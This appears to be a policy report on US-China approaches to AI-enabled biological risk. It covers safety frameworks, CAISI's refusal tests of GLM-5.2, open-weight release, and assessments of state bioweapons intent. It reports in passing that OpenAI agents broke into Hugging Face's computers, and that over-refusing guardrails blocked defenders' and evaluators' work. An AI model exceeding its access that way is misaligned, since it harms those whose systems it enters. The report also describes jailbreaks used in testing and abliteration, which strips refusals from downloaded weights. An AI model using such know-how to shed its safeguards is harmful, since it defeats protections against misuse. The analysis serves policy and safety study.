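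No model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic's precautionary classifications similarly reflect an inability to rule out danger. The tests did not measure uplift in people, but they show that a leading Chinese laboratory was asking much the same question as American developers.

### American thresholds, classifiers and government tests

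In the United States, companies write most of the rules for their own models. They typically define a dangerous level of capability, test each new model against it, and promise stronger safeguards if the model reaches it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets CBRN capability levels and pairs them with measures to secure the model and restrict its deployment. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* lists chemical and biological outcomes among the catastrophes it is meant to prevent.

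xAI has an unusually precise threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test that the company developed with SecureBio. This is easy to check, but it measures the model's willingness to answer and not what someone could do with the answers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes the corresponding safeguards on xAI's Grok 4 as narrow filters for biological and chemical weapons.

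Classifiers are imperfect, as the mixed record of Anthropic's filters with state-linked researchers shows. Each company also decides which dangers its framework covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework that covers biological weapons a zero for explaining its exclusions, because the company did not say why it left out chemical, nuclear and radiological risks.

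CAISI, the US government's main testing body, cannot block a model's release. It tests both American and Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it evaluated in November 2025. According to OhmyNews, the United States has no uniform federal rules and relies instead on company policies and the laws of states such as California.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 did not change this. President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, external auditors and board committees to oversee them, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

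*AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government barred worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because they could find and exploit security flaws. If the report is right, the government can block a particular model even without a standing rule on biological misuse.

China has more binding rules for AI services in general, while American companies have made more detailed promises about biological weapons. Neither the rules nor the promises show how a model responds when someone asks it for dangerous help.

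### Tests of Chinese and American models

The most informative public comparison is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI thought it was probably the world's most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

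CAISI asked GLM-5.2, other Chinese models and American models a private set of sensitive biological questions. AI graders judged whether each answer fully complied with the request and how much relevant detail it contained. GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models. It complied much more often than the American models and gave more detail than they did. It also complied more often than the American models when CAISI added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks were not very effective and often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

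CAISI's evaluation compared the models in the forms that people can use. CAISI ran the American models (GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus) with their system-level safeguards switched on, including any classifiers for particular subjects. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the test did not include any extra filters on Z.ai's service. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap between the models came from weaker refusal training and how much from the lack of a classifier. The distinction would matter little to an attacker, who could download GLM-5.2 as easily as CAISI did.

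The scoring also ignored accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer counted as a failure of the safeguards. That matters because the models' mistakes held back novices in the laboratory trial of 2025. CAISI's general science tests give some idea of how much the models know:

| Model | FrontierScience (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 74.5 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.5 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0 | 95.5 |
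| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 90.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.0 | 92.9 |

FrontierScience uses problems at the level of the international science olympiads, and GPQA Diamond uses multiple-choice questions that most non-experts get wrong. Both cover physics, chemistry and biology together, and neither measures anyone's ability to carry out an attack. The American models were tested with their system-level safeguards off, so that refusals would not hide what they could do. The Chinese models scored only slightly lower on FrontierScience, and GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond.

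The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, and that it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

The two results may differ because SaferAI set tasks and CAISI asked questions. CAISI saw a similar difference in its cyber tests, where GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to work through the steps of building a software attack. Refusal training may therefore stop a model from answering suspicious questions but not from carrying out a series of ordinary-looking steps. But legitimate scientists also need help with dual-use tasks, so a model that refused all such tasks would be of little use in biology.

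Frequent refusals also make a model harder to assess. Before one model's release, SecureBio tested its ability to design dual-use proteins. SecureBio had to correct the results for refusals, which were so frequent that it could not analyze the results much further. To compare capabilities, an evaluator needs a version with the safeguards off, which the developer of a closed model has to agree to provide.

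### Why open weights weaken safeguards

Requests to a closed model go to the developer's computers, so the developer can block them, record them, link them to earlier ones and close the user's account. Anthropic discovered the state-linked biological research on its models this way. A person who downloads an open-weight model can run it on private hardware, where the developer cannot see the requests and its classifiers do not operate.

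The refusals trained into the model are also vulnerable, because users can alter the weights to suppress them, a process called abliteration. CAISI tested only models with their refusal training intact, and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. Refusals may still put off a casual user, but they are unlikely to stop a determined one. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos called safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless," which slightly overstates their weakness. Developers also cannot recall a model after people have copied it.

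How much danger this creates depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. These figures are for cyber capabilities, and the gap in biology could be different. If it is similar, an ability that American companies now restrict with classifiers could be available without them in less than a year, and American safeguards would mostly just delay access to it.

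Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and releasing models openly has suited both China's AI industry and its government, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Open models tend to be cheaper and are easier to adapt, which helps Chinese companies win users from better-known American rivals. Customers can also run the models on their own machines, which helps developers who have trouble buying enough advanced chips to serve the whole world. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same address he spoke of how fast AI was advancing, and The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary.

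American companies also publish model weights, including Meta with its Llama models and OpenAI with gpt-oss in 2025. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, although they acknowledged "real and distinct risks". Anthropic did not sign, so the disagreement exists within the American industry as well as between the two countries. A rule that applied only to Chinese models would not address the risks from American open-weight models.

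### Filtered data, staged release and the case for openness

Filtering the training data is attractive for open models because it does not depend on controlling the user. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, users can't recover that knowledge by removing the model's refusals. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, recommended this approach in 2025.

Filtering training data has limits, however. A user who has the missing material could train the model on it later or supply it with a question. TC260's concern about systems that look things up also applies, since they can retrieve information they didn't learn in training. Developers must also decide what to remove, which is hard because so much of biology is dual-use. Filtering probably works best against novices who don't know what is missing, and much less well against expert teams with their own data.

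Developers can also delay the release of a model's weights. In August 2026, Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time for safety evaluations with vetted security partners and then published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot AI also launched Kimi K3 without its weights on 16 July and planned to release them by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly assessed the model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

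Both cases concerned cyber attacks, where even a short delay can help because companies may be able to repair vulnerable software in that time. Nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in two weeks, so in biology a delay is worthwhile mainly if the developer is willing to act on the test results by retraining the model or keeping its weights private. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a system of this kind, with several levels of access and more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. It would need an agreed biological test and someone with the authority to apply it, and neither country has clearly settled on the test or who would apply it.

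Openness can also improve safety. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) argued that letting independent researchers examine a developer's models helps the developer anticipate risks. American officials at CAISI, for example, could test the Chinese model GLM-5.2 thoroughly without Z.ai's permission. Chinese researchers cannot do the same with a closed American model.

Open models also help defenders. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified their work as an attack. Biologists who study dangerous pathogens could have similar trouble with classifiers. These benefits are a strong reason not to ban open weights altogether, but they don't show that every model is safe to publish. A single release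 could be irreversible and could do far more harm than a delay would.

### Where the two systems overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents, which they read in the original languages. They called an overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings or priorities. They rated the overlap on national security dangers from AI as moderate overall, but judged it "quite strong" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also found moderate overlap on evaluating models and on adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The overlap on risk assessments and disclosure was weak.

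The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and many of the American passages came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The researchers also relied on their own judgement for the ratings and did not formally measure how consistently they coded the texts. Chinese attention to the subject has grown since April 2024, as shown by the passage on biological weapons in Framework 2.0 and by the Shanghai tests. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a white paper that appears to be the first from China's central government to highlight the danger of combining AI with dual-use chemicals.

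The two countries still approach the problem differently. One influential Chinese safety benchmark classed hazardous chemicals as prohibited content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order addressed uplift, meaning the help a model gives a malicious person beyond what they could already find on the internet. A model can pass a content test by refusing to discuss a subject, even if it would help with the same work when described differently. An uplift test could reveal that help, but it is much harder to run and score. Brian Tse, whose organisation Concordia AI worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the laboratory's risk framework, told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

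That leaves room for technical discussion. Both sides could compare how they score refusals, why a model may refuse a question but perform the corresponding task, and how much dangerous knowledge remains after developers filter the training data. They could also agree on how to test an open model after someone has removed its refusals, a test CAISI did not run on GLM-5.2. Some researchers in the two countries already work together. *A Safety Report*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, was led from Fudan University in Shanghai with a co-author at the University of Illinois, and evaluated the safety of both Chinese and American models.

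## What does each government believe the other wants from biology?

American and Chinese researchers could agree on how to test an AI model's knowledge of viruses and still distrust each other's reasons for wanting that knowledge. A government's beliefs about those reasons strongly influence its policy. Sharing the test results looks reckless to Washington if it thinks Beijing is preparing weapons, but keeping them secret looks wasteful if it thinks Beijing mostly fears terrorists and laboratory leaks.

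American analysts have reached opposite recommendations. In *Pathogen as Policy*, a September 2025 report for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, Sobolik warns that China could release an engineered virus and argues for pushing Chinese companies out of American biotechnology. A month later, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus concluded that an arms race in biological weapons was highly unlikely, and that people who exaggerate biological threats often divert limited resources. They disagree with Sobolik more about what governments want from laboratories than about what laboratories can make.

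### Capability and intent

In *Biosecurity 2026*, Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarise a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. Participants from government, the armed forces, universities and industry defined a threat as capability combined with intent. They thought that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea almost certainly had the capability to develop biological weapons. Any country with a modern pharmaceutical industry has much of the same capability, so this judgement is less informative than it sounds. Participants found intent harder to judge. They thought North Korea likely meant to spread biological agents over large areas of South Korea in a major war, but were much less sure of the other three countries' intent.

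The US State Department (2025) defines a biological warfare programme as a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop, produce or keep biological agents for possible use as weapons, so the definition depends on intent.

Dual use makes that approval hard to detect from outside, because vaccine developers and weapons developers both grow pathogens and study how they cause disease, often with the same equipment. Nuclear weapons are easier to spot because the technology's purpose is plainer and a test is visible to everyone. Cross and Carus give Taiwan as an example. Researchers know a good deal about its secret nuclear weapons programme but almost nothing about the biological one it may have had in the 1970s and 1980s.

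Looking for stockpiles doesn't help much either. Countries have rarely kept large stores of biological weapons, and the bigger programmes relied on factories that could make and fill weapons when needed. An intelligence agency that found no stockpile in China would learn little about whether China could produce one in a war.

Even the leaders' wishes may be a poor guide. Cross and Carus note that the SS pursued offensive biological weapons against Hitler's explicit orders. Several other programmes began because an influential scientist promoted the idea, and the search for a military purpose came afterwards. Intent can also change with a new government or a new enemy, so what a country wanted in 1985 is weak evidence of what it wants now.

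AI gives outside observers few new clues about intent, though the company that runs a model can see who is asking. Nathan Paxton, writing for NTI, describes how Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 tried to judge intent by combining technical signs, such as whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic, with context, such as the user's country, the institution's credibility and any effort to hide an identity. Concealment is a useful sign, but the user's country is more awkward to use because it assumes some of the suspicion that the evidence should test.

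Intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated other countries' biological programmes. During the Second World War the Allies thought Germany's programme was more advanced than it was, while Western officials seem to have had no idea how large Japan's was. Late in the Cold War, American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme. According to Cross and Carus, a former director of the US National Intelligence Council called this the country's most significant intelligence failure of the Cold War.

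### American assessments of Russia and China

The State Department reports every year on whether other countries keep their arms control promises. Its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, states without qualification that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is violating the BWC. The department assesses that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and now has a "highly capable" one that could produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes.

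The public evidence for this firm judgement is fairly thin. The State Department cites continuing renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. It also cites a Russian law against disclosing information about the Soviet programme, and annual declarations to other BWC members in which Russia reports "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence work. Secrecy and construction would be expected of a weapons programme, but a secretive government might treat a defensive laboratory the same way. The department says it may hold more information at a higher classification, which outsiders cannot check.

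The department declares Russia and North Korea in violation of the treaty, but not China. It finds that China "previously engaged in activities with potential BW applications", which raises concerns about whether China is complying with the treaty's main ban. It does not claim that China has an offensive programme today, but it assesses that China had one from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. Since China joined the BWC in 1984, this implies that it broke the treaty in its first years as a member. The department lacks the information to determine whether China has eliminated that programme.

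The more recent evidence on China mainly concerns toxins. Chinese institutions study potent marine toxins, some in military-directed research, and China leaves this work out of its annual declarations. The research may well deserve suspicion, but it has little bearing on the fear that China would engineer a pandemic, because toxins do not spread from person to person.

The State Department judges that China "probably is capable of" using publicly available AI tools to advance work with potential weapons applications. This is a modest claim about capability, since almost anyone can use a publicly available tool. The Washington Times (2025) turned it into a claim about behaviour, reporting that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort". A politician who read only the newspaper would think American officials knew much more than they had claimed.

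Small changes in the official wording can also mislead. The Washington Times (2022) quoted that year's finding that China "continued to engage" in worrying dual-use activities. By 2025 the phrase was "previously engaged". The change of verb probably means little, though it looks like a retreat, because the State Department also wrote in 2025 that Chinese military medical institutions had carried out toxin research with potential weapons applications during 2024.

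When Director of National Intelligence Gabbard presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate in March 2026, she warned more generally that the threat from "advancing chemical and biological warfare capabilities continues to grow" (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She named only North Korea as maintaining biological weapons capabilities. She called China the most capable competitor in AI and said separately that AI could aid in designing weapons, but she did not link China's AI to biological weapons. Little can be inferred from this omission, because the speech was short and her office's written assessment (ODNI 2026) has its own section on weapons of mass destruction.

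China has given American officials few chances to question it about their suspicions. In 2020 it failed to join a video meeting about them, citing unspecified technical problems, according to The Washington Times (2021). This was the first such refusal in four years, and China refused again the following year. It may have refused because it had something to hide, or because it was angry about being accused in the first year of the pandemic.

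### The case for alarm

Mauroni and Cross (2025), in *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, argue that American planners are still preparing for an obsolete Cold War scenario in which aircraft or missiles spread germs over a wide area. They are more worried that China could use newer agents on a limited scale during an invasion of Taiwan, to give its forces an edge as they set out from the mainland. China's nuclear arsenal would make the United States reluctant to retaliate, particularly if few Americans died.

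Al Mauroni has worked on American chemical and biological defence for 40 years, and Glenn Cross was a senior intelligence officer responsible for analysing biological weapons. They admit that there is little reliable public information about any offensive Chinese programme, and that the US government has stopped short of claiming one exists. Their evidence of intent comes mostly from what Chinese officers and military scholars wrote between 2005 and 2020.

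Some of those writings are unsettling. In 2005 Guo Jiwei, then a colonel, imagined agents that would "attack only key enemies without harming ordinary people". In 2015 He Fuchu, the president of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, and a co-author praised developing weapons to interfere with people's consciousness. In 2017 Zhang Shibo, a retired president of China's National Defence University, wrote that biotechnology was showing offensive potential, including possible genetic attacks on particular ethnic groups.

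These passages show that prominent officers had thought about attacking with biology, but not that anyone ordered a weapon. Officers in many countries speculate about technologies that their governments never build. Mauroni and Cross rely particularly on the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, to conclude that China will likely be prepared to use biotechnology offensively. But an officer who feared an attack on China could also have written the passage they quote, which lists new biological weapons and ethnic genetic attacks alongside epidemics, climate change and migration, and then calls for a better "strategic response ability".

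Mauroni and Cross are also worried by the lack of more recent Chinese publications on the subject, because the work may now be classified. Participants at the Livermore workshop recalled a 2020 Chinese defence paper that disclaimed any interest in offensive biological weapons and described a focus on defence, particularly of the food supply. By their account, China has said nothing public about biological weapons since. They thought this silence could mean either that China had started secret programmes or that its priorities had not changed.

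Evidence that fits both explanations equally well doesn't favor either one. China also hasn't been completely silent. It still files its annual declarations under the BWC, and in November 2025 it published a white paper on arms control and nonproliferation. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* quotes the white paper on human responsibility for AI.

Sobolik goes further than Mauroni and Cross. He believes advances in biotechnology could allow China's army to release a virus that targets certain ethnic groups and spares Han Chinese. He cites scholars at a Chinese military university who have discussed "ethnic-specific genetic weapons" as a deterrent, and notes that much of China's gene-editing research takes place at military medical facilities. He offers no evidence that such a virus exists or that anyone in China has tried to make one.

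Sobolik also describes two incidents in the United States. In one, local officials found an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, in December 2022. The workers identified themselves as Chinese nationals, and inspectors found genetically engineered mice and potentially infectious agents, including Ebola. The man in charge was wanted in Canada for stealing American intellectual property. The discovery showed that American oversight of private laboratories was weak, but Sobolik's account does not connect the laboratory's work to an order from Beijing.

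In the other incident, in June 2025, the US Department of Justice accused two Chinese nationals of smuggling *Fusarium graminearum*, a fungus that attacks wheat and other grains. The department called the fungus "a potential agroterrorism weapon". Sobolik calls the incident attempted agroterrorism, and infers that Beijing at least wants to keep the ability to attack America's food supply. But the charges he lists are conspiracy, false statements, visa fraud and smuggling, not terrorism, and an accusation against two people is weak evidence of a government's intentions. Sobolik himself says the fungus already causes billions of dollars of losses worldwide every year.

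Much of his other evidence is commercial. Chinese companies sell cheap genetic sequencing, supply ingredients to American drug makers and work with military laboratories on vaccines. Sobolik treats this as part of a single Chinese strategy, in which China might also withhold vaccines from its enemies if it dominated production. The worry about dependence is reasonable even if China has no interest in biological weapons. But China has ample reason apart from weapons to want a large biotechnology industry. At Livermore, one participant emphasised that China and others often steal biotechnology, and according to the summary, the main purpose is probably economic.

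### The case for scepticism

Cross also co-wrote the sceptical paper, in which he and Seth Carus argue that states have mostly rejected biological weapons because the weapons are not very useful, and that new technology has not changed this. By their count, only about two dozen countries have had organised programmes since 1900, and the number active at once peaked at no more than ten in the late 1970s. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. The number of states that analysts now think are pursuing such weapons is historically low, even counting China and Iran.

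Covid-19 may have made biological weapons even less attractive, because it reminded every government that contagious diseases are hard to control. Cross and Carus do not expect AI to overcome these objections by itself, because a government would still need a reason to want the weapon. They call it technological determinism to assume that a country will build a weapon because it can.

Cross's two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. In both, Cross rejects the old view of biological weapons as a means of mass attack over wide areas. In June, Cross and Mauroni wrote that the weapons have "limited utility in a small set of situations". In October, Cross and Carus accepted that states might use them for assassinations, sabotage, attacks on crops or disruption before a war. A reader could accept both papers and conclude that a Chinese pandemic weapon is very unlikely, but that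 a covert attack on a military base is somewhat more plausible.

The papers differ on how to fill the gaps in the evidence. Cross and Carus criticise analysts who infer a country's present intent from its past programme or its scientific research. Mauroni and Cross do nearly the same thing when they draw on China's historical programme, its integrated civilian and military research, and old articles by its officers. The October paper by Cross and Carus is the better guide, because if research ability and speculative writing were enough to establish intent, several countries with no known weapons programme would also appear to intend to build biological weapons.

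Scepticism also has a weakness. Cross and Carus say that no state has responded to a rival's biological weapons by starting its own programme, but they also say that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect covert programmes, especially small ones. If so, nobody can be confident that no state has responded this way. Their evidence about the use of biological weapons is stronger, because a large attack would be harder to hide than a laboratory, though they acknowledge that small attacks may have gone unnoticed.

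The Livermore participants did not resolve the question either. Buchanan and colleagues report that the near-total absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation". Technical barriers seemed low to the participants, and deterrence seemed weak. Some suggested that armed forces had never worked out how such weapons would fit their plans, while others suggested that leaders thought mass attacks too escalatory. If the reasons for states' restraint are unknown, nobody can be sure it will last once AI makes the weapons easier to design or control.

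The workshop's summary also describes adversary intentions as "poorly understood", and leaves open whether they are secrets or mysteries. In intelligence work, a secret is a fact that a spy could in principle discover, while a mystery has no answer yet, perhaps because the leaders have not made up their minds. If China's intentions are a mystery, better spying would not reveal them, and American behaviour might still influence what they become.

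### The view from Beijing

Chinese organisations mostly present terrorism and accidents as the danger. TC260, for example, warned about extremists and terrorists in 2025. In February 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) said in a joint statement that unofficial talks had shown "significant agreement" about the biological risks facing both countries. They called for cooperation to stop non-state actors misusing biology, and for joint international work to assess new dangers, including those from AI.

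The statement is evidence that Chinese experts can discuss the subject in the same terms as Americans. It does not commit the Chinese government, and bioterrorism, the shared priority, may be the smaller danger. Participants at Livermore expected the threat of bioterrorism to remain relatively low, because almost no terrorist organisations want biological weapons. Most prefer dramatic attacks that people will immediately connect with them. The participants thought the rare apocalyptic groups that might want a biological weapon were too small to make one, even with AI.

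Washington suspects China of biological warfare work, and Beijing accuses the United States of the same. Chinese officials have called for an investigation of Fort Detrick, a US Army biodefence centre in Maryland. According to the Livermore participants, China and Russia have also alleged that the United States uses its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which helps other countries secure dangerous materials, for biological warfare work. The participants considered this disinformation, and some feared that Russia and China were weakening the taboo against biological weapons by spreading it.

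It is hard to tell how much of this Chinese leaders believe, since a government can spread a charge that it knows to be false. But China has historical reasons to fear biological attack. Japan used biological weapons on Chinese people within living memory. The United States had a large offensive programme until the end of the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union are the only countries known to have developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale.

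American discussion of biotechnology may also sound threatening in Beijing. Buchanan and colleagues describe leadership in the field as a national imperative, partly for "military advantage". Mauroni and Cross want the Pentagon to open an office to research biological threats and use new biotechnologies. Neither proposes a biological weapon, but a Chinese analyst who read American sources as Sobolik reads Chinese ones could still make a frightening case. Some participants at Livermore wanted the United States to counter such fears with trust-building measures, although officials would first have to decide what they could disclose without revealing sensitive capabilities.

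The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 has made both sides less willing to accept each other's explanations. Nobody has established whether the virus passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In April 2025 the White House blamed a laboratory leak, and later that month a Chinese government white paper suggested that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States. Americans who believe in a leak tend to see China as careless and secretive. Chinese officials have reason to expect that if they report another outbreak promptly, foreigners will use the report against them. The suspicion already affects policy, as the Trump administration has moved to prohibit American funding in countries of concern, such as China, for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible.

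Beijing also complains about access to technology, which is why TC260 counts export controls among the dangers of AI. American officials usually say the controls are meant to keep advanced AI from strengthening China's armed forces. A Chinese official might see them as an attempt to keep China weak, and both interpretations could be correct.

### Could suspicion over AI lead to biological weapons?

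Paxton, who leads global biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, thinks this resentment could affect decisions about weapons. He draws on Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on how they interpret ambiguous signals than on facts, and that suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others.

Paxton applies this to the AI race. Prominent Americans, from the Republican senator Ted Cruz to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, want to preserve their country's lead in AI and keep China from sharing the gains. Leading figures also say AI has perhaps a 10–25% chance of ending humanity. A Chinese leader who heard both messages might conclude that the United States wanted sole control of something extremely dangerous. American reassurances would then carry little weight, and the suspicion could extend to biology.

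In Paxton's view, a state's interest in biological weapons begins with its broader strategy. A government might want them for security, prestige or the survival of the regime, or because part of the bureaucracy wanted more autonomy. American policy on chips and AI models might therefore affect whether China seeks biological weapons, even though that policy isn't directly about biology.

The early steps of this argument are easier to accept than the last one. If China felt shut out of AI, its obvious response would be to build its own chips and models, which it is already doing. Biological weapons would be a strange substitute, and Paxton himself says they are unpredictable and slow compared with other weapons.

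Cross and Carus doubt that fear of a rival has often been the main reason for building biological weapons. They point out that for about a decade Russia has accused the United States and others of running biological weapons programmes, and no country appears to have armed in response. This is weaker evidence than they suggest because, by their own account, most of the world rejected the Russian claims. The episode shows only that governments do not respond to accusations they disbelieve. It does not address Paxton's concern, which is a government that sincerely believes the worst about its rival.

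The Allied programmes of the Second World War come closer to such a case. The Allies wanted to be able to retaliate against a German biological attack, and they overestimated how advanced Germany's weapons were. Cross and Carus argue that in the United States, poor intelligence about Germany served to justify a programme that influential scientists already favoured. If that is right, fear helped people who already wanted the weapon to get their way. In China or the United States today, a mistaken report about the rival's use of AI in biology could similarly strengthen officials who were already asking for a weapon, though it would probably not persuade a reluctant leadership to build one.

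### What each judgement leads to

A rival may be arming itself, acting carelessly and fearing terrorists all at once, or each may be true of a different part of its government. Policymakers still tend to treat one of these as the main problem, and each choice has its own risks.

| The rival is thought to be mainly | Policy that follows | Cost if the judgement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arming | Withhold AI and biotechnology, strengthen defences and prepare to punish an attack | A frightened rival sees its fears confirmed and may start the programme that the policy was meant to deter. Both countries lose early warning of outbreaks and help against terrorists. |
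| Careless | Press for safer laboratories, exchange safety practices and stop funding risky experiments | If the rival is arming, its weapons scientists gain safer facilities and a deliberate release may pass for an accident. If it is already careful, the pressure looks like an accusation and it may report less. |
| Afraid of terrorism and accidents | Cooperate on DNA screening, outbreak warnings and tests of AI models | If the rival is arming, it may learn which dangerous capabilities AI models have and where the other side's defences are weak, while the other side prepares too little for an attack. |

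## What is the case for competing, and what would it involve?

The strongest case for competing with China in biology holds even if Beijing has no intention of building weapons. The country that leads in AI and biotechnology will probably detect new diseases and have medicines for them sooner. That helps whether a disease came from a weapons programme, a laboratory leak or an animal.

### What a lead is worth

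Covid-19 is the usual example. Sobolik credits mRNA vaccines, which cause the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, with letting the United States leave the pandemic quickly. China had weaker vaccines and lower vaccination rates, and relied on severe lockdowns. The word "quickly" overstates the American success, since more than a million Americans died. One of the two main vaccines also came from Pfizer's partnership with a German company, BioNTech, so the example supports having capable allies as much as it supports American dominance.

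American medicine also depends on Chinese factories. According to Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*, a legal overview, China controls the raw or key starting materials for 94% of the antibiotic amoxicillin, 74% of the blood thinner heparin and 70% of the painkiller acetaminophen. Beijing could cut off these supplies in a confrontation. A pandemic could also interrupt them if Chinese factories closed or the government kept the drugs for its own patients.

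Many Americans fear that their lead is disappearing. The Livermore workshop's participants thought that the United States had strong capacities but no evident strategy, while China had both. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it, warned in 2025 that if China gets there first, "no matter how fast we run, we will never catch up." That claim fits poorly with China's own rise from far behind in little more than a decade. A more modest worry is easier to defend. A country that loses its factories and skilled staff may need years to rebuild them, and an outbreak could come before it finishes.

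Advocates of competition also distrust cooperation. A rival might learn something useful from talks about how AI could help someone make a pathogen. Some participants at Livermore complained that open science already gives American and allied data to competitors who offer little in return. A rival can also negotiate to gain time, or sign an agreement as cover for violating it, as the Soviet Union did with the BWC.

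### Restrictions on suppliers and investment

The BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law, uses federal buying power to move work away from Chinese suppliers. Once its bans take effect, federal agencies may not buy equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", or pay for them through grants and loans. Agencies also may not contract with a business that uses such equipment or services to do the federal work, though the business can still use them for its other customers.

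Earlier versions of the BIOSECURE Act named particular Chinese companies. The final version leaves the naming to officials, as Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law In The United States* (2026) explains. The White House budget office must publish the first list by December 2026, drawing partly on the Pentagon's existing list of Chinese military companies. The bans cannot begin until new procurement rules are in place. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) expects them to begin in mid-to-late 2028 if agencies use all the time available, with existing contracts protected until about 2033.

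The case of WuXi AppTec shows how hard it is to list a company or replace it. WuXi does research and manufacturing for other drug companies, and earned about 65% of its 2023 revenue from American customers. The Pentagon put it on the military list on 8 June 2026, saying that the Chinese state indirectly owned it and that it had indirect links to the army. WuXi sued three days later. In August a federal court found that the company would probably win and ordered a preliminary injunction, and in November the Pentagon took it off the list. The case continues, and either the Pentagon or the budget office could still list the company. The Chinese genetics companies BGI and MGI were already on the military list, and Novogene joined it in June, according to Mondaq's *Recent Federal Developments Targeting China-Linked Companies And Overseas Biotechnology Investments And Collaboration* (2026).

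In a 2024 industry survey of 124 biopharmaceutical companies, 79% had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturer, and 52% said that moving production of a marketed medicine could take two to eight years. American companies told the Commission that they would need at least eight years to replace WuXi's services. The BIOSECURE Act's slow timetable is therefore sensible, but it means that the law will do little to reduce American dependence this decade.

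Another part of the same defence law, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, covers American investment in Chinese technology companies. The Act does not mention biotechnology, but it lets the Treasury add sectors, and on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed adding biotechnology. Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026) describes an outright ban on covered investments, including many share purchases and joint ventures. The ban would have exceptions for publicly traded companies, and investors could request a national-interest exemption. The public can comment until 7 December, and the law requires final rules by 13 March 2027.

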